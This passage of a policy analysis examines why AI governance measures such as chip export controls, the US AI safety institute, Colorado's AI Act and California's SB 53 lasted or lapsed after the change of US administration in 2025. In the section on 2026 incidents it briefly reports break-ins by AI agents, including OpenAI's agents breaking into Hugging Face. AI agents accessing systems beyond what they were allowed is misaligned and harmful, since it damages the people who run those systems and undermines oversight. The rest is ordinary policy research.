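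Foster shows how this can protect even a policy of not enforcing a law. Under Obama, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that state law allowed, and an industry grew up in those states. Trump's first attorney general, Jeff Sessions, opposed legalisation and withdrew the instructions in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear sign that federal prosecutors had resumed these cases. Foster argues that the businesses and their supporters had become strong enough to make a crackdown politically difficult. By contrast, each change of party in the White House has reversed the policy on American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. He argues that this policy did not strengthen either side.

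The cannabis case is one example chosen to illustrate a mathematical model, and Trump may have cared less than Sessions did. The idea can still be tested in Illinois, which will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 1 January 2028. If beneficiaries make a policy harder to repeal, the legislature should find the requirement easier to remove in 2027, before any auditor has earned a fee, than in 2030. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law less than seven weeks before the law would have taken effect, when nobody had yet gained from it.

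Companies that have spent money complying with a measure may also defend it, or at least lose interest in repealing it. Lowande and Poznansky give the example of a president who opens an area of sea to oil drilling. Once energy companies have built rigs there, a ban costs them far more than it would have before. By this reasoning, AI measures whose compliance dates had passed by 20 January 2025 should have lasted better than those with later dates.

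Early evidence is mixed on whether measures are more likely to survive once compliance is required. The chip export controls, in force since 2022, remain, while the Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule two days before exporters had to comply. But the deadline for agencies to adopt safeguards for their own AI use passed in December 2024, and the White House budget office still shortened the list of safeguards four months later. Agencies may not have spent enough on the safeguards by then to care about keeping them.

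Sunk costs can also turn companies against stricter rules. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the existing chip export rule, so it stood to lose when the government required a licence anyway. Companies that have made this kind of investment are likely to lobby against tightening a rule as much as against repealing it.

### Where the studies fit AI badly

Almost all these figures count formal endings. Lewis counted an agency as closed only if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed together. The US institute has been renamed twice and its mission has partly changed, but it is still in NIST, so it would count as a survivor. If the White House took it over and changed its tasks again, it would probably count as closed, even if the same people were still testing the same models. The institute might not appear in his data, because he left out offices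 too small for the directory.

*Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of all executive orders from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more than one group. Studies of these orders have a similar gap because presidents choose among the labels as they like, so a "superseded" order may have changed completely or hardly at all. A count of formal repeals would also have recorded the diffusion rule as in force for 18 months after officials stopped enforcing it.

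Whether an order remains in force is largely separate from whether agencies carry it out. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* calls for research on when, how and why agencies implement presidents' directives. Lowande and Poznansky cite Patashnik's book for the point that fights over implementation can pull a law away from its stated aim even if no one repeals it.

The counts are also hard to apply to the AI measures because they follow measures over decades, and in January 2025 most of the AI measures were under two years old. The first company commitments were 18 months old, the US institute 14 months, and the diffusion rule five days. Only the chip controls were older, at 27 months. Patashnik says programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, and these measures were at the start of theirs when an opposing president took office. Few had been running long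 enough to gain defenders.

The research also covers only federal action. It does not measure how long companies keep voluntary promises, how often states repeal their own laws under federal pressure, or what happens to an international body when one government loses interest. Extending the reasoning about how many people must agree to those cases suggests that a promise one company can drop alone should weaken sooner than an arrangement among ten governments, but the repeal rates above do not show how much sooner.

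## Legal basis, national-security purpose and industry support compared across the cases

A measure might have lasted because it had a basis in statute, served national security, or had industry support. The table lists these three factors beside each outcome. California's SB 53 did not exist in January 2025, but it is useful to compare with Colorado's law.

| Measure | Legal form | Did a statute permit or require it? | Stated purpose | Industry's position | December 2025 | December 2026 |
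|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 company commitments | Promises | Neither | Safety, security and trust | Signed voluntarily | Kept, on thin evidence | Weakened |
| US institute | Office in a department | Permitted | AI safety; later security and competition | Supported it | Repurposed | Weakened |
| Chip controls on China | Agency rules | Permitted | National security | Nvidia wanted to sell more | Weakened | Weakened, but stricter on rentals |
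| AI diffusion rule | Agency rule | Permitted | National security and foreign policy | Strongly opposed | Dormant | Dropped, with narrower chip licences in its place |
| Reporting duty | Order, survey and proposed rule | Permitted | National defence | Little on record | Dropped | Dropped |
| Memorandum on agencies' AI | Budget office memorandum | Required, but not its particular safeguards | Rights and safety; later faster adoption too | Little on record | Replaced | Replaced |
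| Colorado AI Act | State statute | Was itself a statute | Preventing discrimination | xAI sued | On the books, start delayed | Replaced |
| California SB 53 | State statute | Is itself a statute | Preventing catastrophes | Leading developers already did much of it | Signed, not yet in force | In force |
| International AI Safety Report | Summit agreement | Neither | Shared scientific evidence | Companies reviewed drafts | Kept | Kept |
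| Network of institutes | Joint statement | Neither | Common safety tests; later measurement | Little on record | Repurposed | Repurposed |

The International AI Safety Report is the only measure from before January 2025 that counts as kept at both dates. No US statute authorized it, it had no national-security purpose, and industry gave it only modest help. Of the four measures that statutes permitted, two were weaker by December 2026 and two were gone. Of the three measures that had a security purpose from the start, only the chip controls remain.

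Comparing similar cases is more informative than these counts. If two measures shared a statute or an author but ended differently, the cause must be something else that differed between them, though there are usually several such differences.

### China chip controls and the diffusion rule

BIS wrote both the China controls and the diffusion rule under the 2018 export control law and justified both on security grounds. In its summary of the diffusion rule, BIS called the controls "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The China controls remained in force, although officials loosened them. Officials stopped enforcing the diffusion rule two days before exporters had to comply.

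The cases differed most in their targets. Kharon, a sanctions and trade-risk research firm, noted that BIS issued three guidance documents in the week it abandoned the diffusion rule, and concluded that the administration was focusing more narrowly on China. In one of the documents, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

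Nvidia disliked both the China controls and the diffusion rule, but the diffusion rule also angered cloud companies and friendly governments. The law firm O'Melveny reported that BIS cited harm to innovation, lost access to world markets, and damage to diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe when it withdrew the rule. Timing may also have mattered, because the China controls had operated for 27 months when Trump took office and the diffusion rule was five days old.

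These two cases are strong evidence that neither statutory authority nor a security purpose was enough to save a rule. They fit better with the view that officials kept rules that suited their aims and offended fewer people.

The November 2026 rental rule revived part of the diffusion rule's purpose, and a law firm's alert about it, published by Legal 500, was titled *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). WilmerHale pointed out that the new rule's threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP is less than half of what the diffusion rule let a buyer receive without a licence, although the new limit applies only to computing power for Chinese and other restricted customers. The Trump administration had therefore accepted the aim of preventing China from getting access to chips through third countries, but it did not revive the aim of keeping the largest training sites in the United States and allied countries.

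### The reporting duty and the memorandum on agencies' AI

The reporting duty and the memorandum both came from Biden's Executive Order 14110, but only the reporting duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order. The White House budget office later replaced the memorandum with a similar one.

The Defense Production Act allowed the government to ask AI developers for information, while the AI in Government Act required a memorandum. This contrast is the best evidence that a statute protects a measure only when it requires that measure.

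But the memorandum was also a finished document that applied to agencies, while the reporting rule was only a proposal for companies. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Trump's first-day freeze on new regulations covered the reporting rule and a similar proposal for cloud companies with foreign customers. ARI added that some Republicans in Congress already considered the Defense Production Act the wrong law for collecting such reports.

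The parts of the memorandum had the same author and date, so comparing them removes most of these differences. The budget office kept the yearly inventories and compliance plans, which Congress requires. It removed several safeguards that it had not tied to a particular statute, including notice to people affected by AI decisions.

Even here, the administration's aims could explain much of why the measures survived. Trump had started the inventories himself in 2020. He also kept the chief AI officers, who can help agencies adopt AI faster, although no statute requires them.

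NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework before Order 14110, so the revocation did not affect it, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI agents. However, the framework is also voluntary, and companies had little reason to fight it. The 2025 Action Plan called only for deletions from the framework.

### California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act

Democratic governors signed both California's SB 53 and Colorado's AI law, and Trump's December 2025 order threatened state AI laws in general. Since both were state statutes, legal form cannot explain why SB 53 took effect on schedule but Colorado replaced its law before companies had to comply.

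SB 53 covers a few wealthy developers and catastrophic risks, while Colorado's law covered ordinary businesses and discrimination, a subject the administration was removing from federal policy.

California settled its main compromises before SB 53 passed, while Colorado's governor signed its AI law first and the state negotiated afterwards. SB 53 therefore looks durable partly because its opponents had already won concessions, so its survival is weak evidence that industry's objections did not matter.

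Utah's HB 286 dealt with the same dangers as SB 53 but died after the White House objected, which makes it harder to explain a measure's survival by its subject.

Colorado kept some protections. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, reports that the replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives consumers notice, a way to correct errors and human review. Only the attorney general can enforce it. The federal budget office had removed the duty to notify people when it rewrote its memorandum a year earlier. Protections may be harder to remove from a statute than from a memorandum, although Colorado's legislators may simply have valued notice more than federal officials did.

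### The US institute and the International AI Safety Report

Both projects date from the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Neither has its own statute, and both concern risks from the most capable models. The Commerce Department runs the institute, while Britain administers the report. The institute has since been renamed twice and lost much of its freedom to publish. The report kept its chair and its purpose after the United States withdrew its support.

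The obvious explanation is that the report is hosted outside Washington, but the two projects also do different work. The institute tests unreleased models from American companies, so the White House has good reason to want control of it. The report summarises research that is mostly public.

Britain's AI institute is a closer match for the American one. Both date from the same month, do similar work and have no statutory basis. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, points out that the British government renamed its institute within 15 months and narrowed its scope for political reasons. Hosting a project in Britain protected it from US policy changes but not from British ones. Still, the British institute had more money and apparently more influence than the American one in 2026.

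The move away from "safety" also happened outside the United States. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, notes that the summits' names changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi, and argues that each change, including the two institutes' new names, had its own cause. Some of the change would probably have happened under a different American president.

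The network of institutes supports the same limited conclusion. Members changed its name and stated aims, but it kept operating, with Britain as coordinator. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* called the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint tests. That judgment was too harsh, since members completed their first guidance document three months later.

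### How much the legal basis explains

Statutory authority did little to protect a measure, because officials can use the same power to loosen or tighten a rule. Within five weeks in spring 2025, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to require licences for Nvidia's H20 and then stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

A statutory mandate gave better protection, but only to what the statute named. Congress required a memorandum and inventories, and both still exist. The safeguards became weaker because Congress had left their content to the budget office. Research on policy repeal suggests that mandated measures should end less often than others, but one federal example is too few to test that.

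*Between Niti and Nyaya* makes a stronger claim, that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". It divides protections into three kinds. Executive measures that help the government keep track of its own AI, such as inventories, came quickly and lasted through changes of administration. Rights that an agency grants to people affected by AI also came quickly, but the agency could withdraw them. Statutory rights took longer but were durable.

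The federal memorandum fits this scheme well, but Colorado's 2024 law does not, since the state replaced it before it took effect. The study's own European example also fits poorly, because the EU put its duties for high-risk AI systems in legislation and then postponed those for stand-alone systems to December 2027. Legal form affects how hard it is to remove a protection but does not alone determine it.

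In mid-2026 Transformer applied the argument to the US institute, saying that writing its role into law would help shield it from political influence and from "a hostile administration", but only if the law also protected its freedom to publish.

A statute can also entrench a weak measure. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation", 2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass Representative Jay Obernolte's summer bill before Democrats take over on 3 January 2027. It said the bill would give the office $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That figure matches Obernolte's June draft, but the bill that passed committee authorises $20 million.

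### How much a security purpose explains

The diffusion rule and the reporting duty both had a national-security purpose, but neither lasted. Officials could also dispute whether a measure served national security, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute. The renamed office would still test models for vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

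Securitisation theory is about how leaders turn an issue into a security threat. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the EU and China, argues that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but explains little about what governments then do. In the American cases, a security purpose helped to determine which subjects stayed in policy, but not whether the government would use a licence, a voluntary test or a secret briefing. Biological weapons and cyberattacks remained in the institute's mission, while discrimination was dropped from much of federal policy.

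Security arguments even worked against part of a measure that survived, when officials stopped the testing office from publishing most of its assessments.

A fair test of whether a security purpose helped measures survive would need binding federal rules that regulated AI companies for other reasons, and none of the eight groups includes one. The chip controls, the diffusion rule and the reporting duty all had a security purpose, so the cases cannot show how, for example, a federal consumer protection rule would have fared.

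### How much industry support explains

Industry's objections probably helped end the diffusion rule. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed to H200 sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They also cite a New York Times account that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

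Companies had less success with legislatures. They wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but both attempts in 2025 failed, and Connecticut's governor signed a law that a trade group had asked him to veto. Nvidia did help keep the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defence law, but the White House also opposed the act.

Industry also failed to get a law making the US institute permanent. In 2024 more than 45 organisations wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee to ask Congress for one. ARI, which helped to lead the coalition, named Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir among its supporters. In the last weeks of that Congress, lawmakers from both parties hoped to attach such a bill to the defence law, and Republicans were more optimistic, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

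Industry continued to support the office under Trump. The trade group SIIA urged the Senate to move quickly on a bill to authorise it, in a letter published by Senator Young's office. This support may have helped to keep the office open, but it did not stop the White House from removing the director after four days or save the published assessments.

Companies therefore had the most influence when a few officials could act alone, and when the companies wanted to stop a measure or sell a product. There is much weaker evidence that their support can preserve a measure in its original form. "Industry" also covers companies with different interests, such as a chipmaker that wants to sell to China and a developer that wants a government tester.

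### How many people must agree

Whether a measure survived is more closely related to how many people had to agree to change it than to its legal basis, national-security purpose or industry support. Anthropic could decide alone to drop its promise to pause. Trump revoked Order 14110 with one signature, and Commerce officials renamed the institute and suspended the diffusion rule. Replacing Colorado's law required both chambers of the legislature and the governor. Overriding every state's AI laws would have required Congress and the president, and both attempts in 2025 failed.

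This explanation covers much of the argument about legal basis, since a statute matters largely because many people must agree to repeal it. It also explains why authority alone gave so little protection, because one department could change the rules.

Legal basis shows how easily a measure could be repealed but not whether anyone wants to repeal it. BIS could have ended the China chip controls as quickly as it suspended the diffusion rule, but it only loosened them. Any member of the network of institutes could have left, but none did.

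The same obstacles can prevent new measures. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan AI laws in 2027 but considers their scope and timing uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

### Fit with the new administration's aims

An administration may keep its predecessor's AI governance measures if it can use them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) presents a theoretical model of governments that run part of their administration with AI. In the model, a successor may keep the inherited procedures meant to control these systems because it can learn to satisfy them while pursuing different ends. The paper concerns AI used by governments, not rules for AI companies, so it supports the idea only by analogy.

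Still, several American cases look similar. Trump's officials kept the institute's staff and testing agreements but also had it assess Chinese models and oppose foreign regulation. They kept the chip controls and used them to claim a share of Nvidia's sales to China. They kept the chief AI officers while asking agencies to adopt AI faster.

This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence of an administration's aims is what it kept. One way to avoid this is to use only aims that the administration wrote down before it chose what to keep. Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 set out a policy of American AI dominance. From that policy, an observer would have expected fewer equity rules and lighter burdens on companies, which is what happened.

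Fit with stated aims does not clearly predict the outcome on chips, however, because supporters and opponents of H200 sales both claimed to be protecting American dominance. It is therefore a better predictor of which subjects survived than of how strict the rules would be.

### The incidents of 2026

Several measures changed soon after public alarm grew in 2026. The Associated Press reported that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. The White House accord followed that summer's break-ins by AI agents.

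The Nvidia scandal had a similar effect on chip policy. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November rental rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Morrison Foerster also placed the rule in the context of worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense oversight by Congress. A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, Lau and colleagues report. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

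The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. The New York Times broke the story on 29 October, and BIS released the rule about two and a half weeks later, which is little time to write a complicated regulation. BIS gave advances in cloud computing as its reason for the rule and did not mention Nvidia.

Some of the shift came before the summer's incidents. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Greater concern about what the newest models could do may explain the agreements better than any one accident.

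Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI described the pattern to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", meaning long quiet periods interrupted by short bursts of change. This fits the second year of the reversal better than the first, because the incidents came too late to affect the decisions of early 2025. The incidents also did not determine the form of the response. The administration chose a voluntary accord after the break-ins and used an existing export law after the Nvidia scandal.

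### How far ten cases can go

The cases are few, and the factors tend to occur together. No federal measure combined a statutory mandate with a security purpose, so nobody can separate their effects or observe their combined effect. A bill to ban advanced chip sales to China would be the first to combine them if it became law. Measures that one person could end were also often new, tied to Biden and still waiting for a final rule.

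The outcomes are open to dispute. MeriTalk wrote that the US office had survived the change of administration, while an article in Tech Policy Press argued that the new name reflected a new purpose. The original institute had started from the premise that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". If the only test is whether the office stayed open, it was kept, and industry support would look like a better explanation. Similarly, someone who gave more weight to the November rental rule than to H200 sales might count the China chip controls as kept, which would strengthen the case for a security purpose.

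Hindsight is a further problem, because anyone who judges the cases in December 2026 already knows how they turned out. Forecasts made earlier avoid it:

- In late 2024, Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* warned that, without a statute, the Commerce Department could change the institute's scope or close it. Lutnick changed its scope in June 2025.
- In January 2025, ARI expected the institute to get a new name that stressed innovation and American leadership, and the budget office to drop the language of "rights-impacting" AI. Both forecasts were largely right.
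- That month Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance told IAPP that work finished under Biden's order would probably stay unless agencies replaced it. This was correct but hard to get wrong.
- In February 2025, after reports that the government would dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff, Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for". It is still testing models.

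The first two forecasts, which relied on legal form and the administration's stated aims, were more accurate than the one based on planned staff cuts. All four came from people who were watching the institute or Biden's order. None covered chip controls, where officials changed direction most often.
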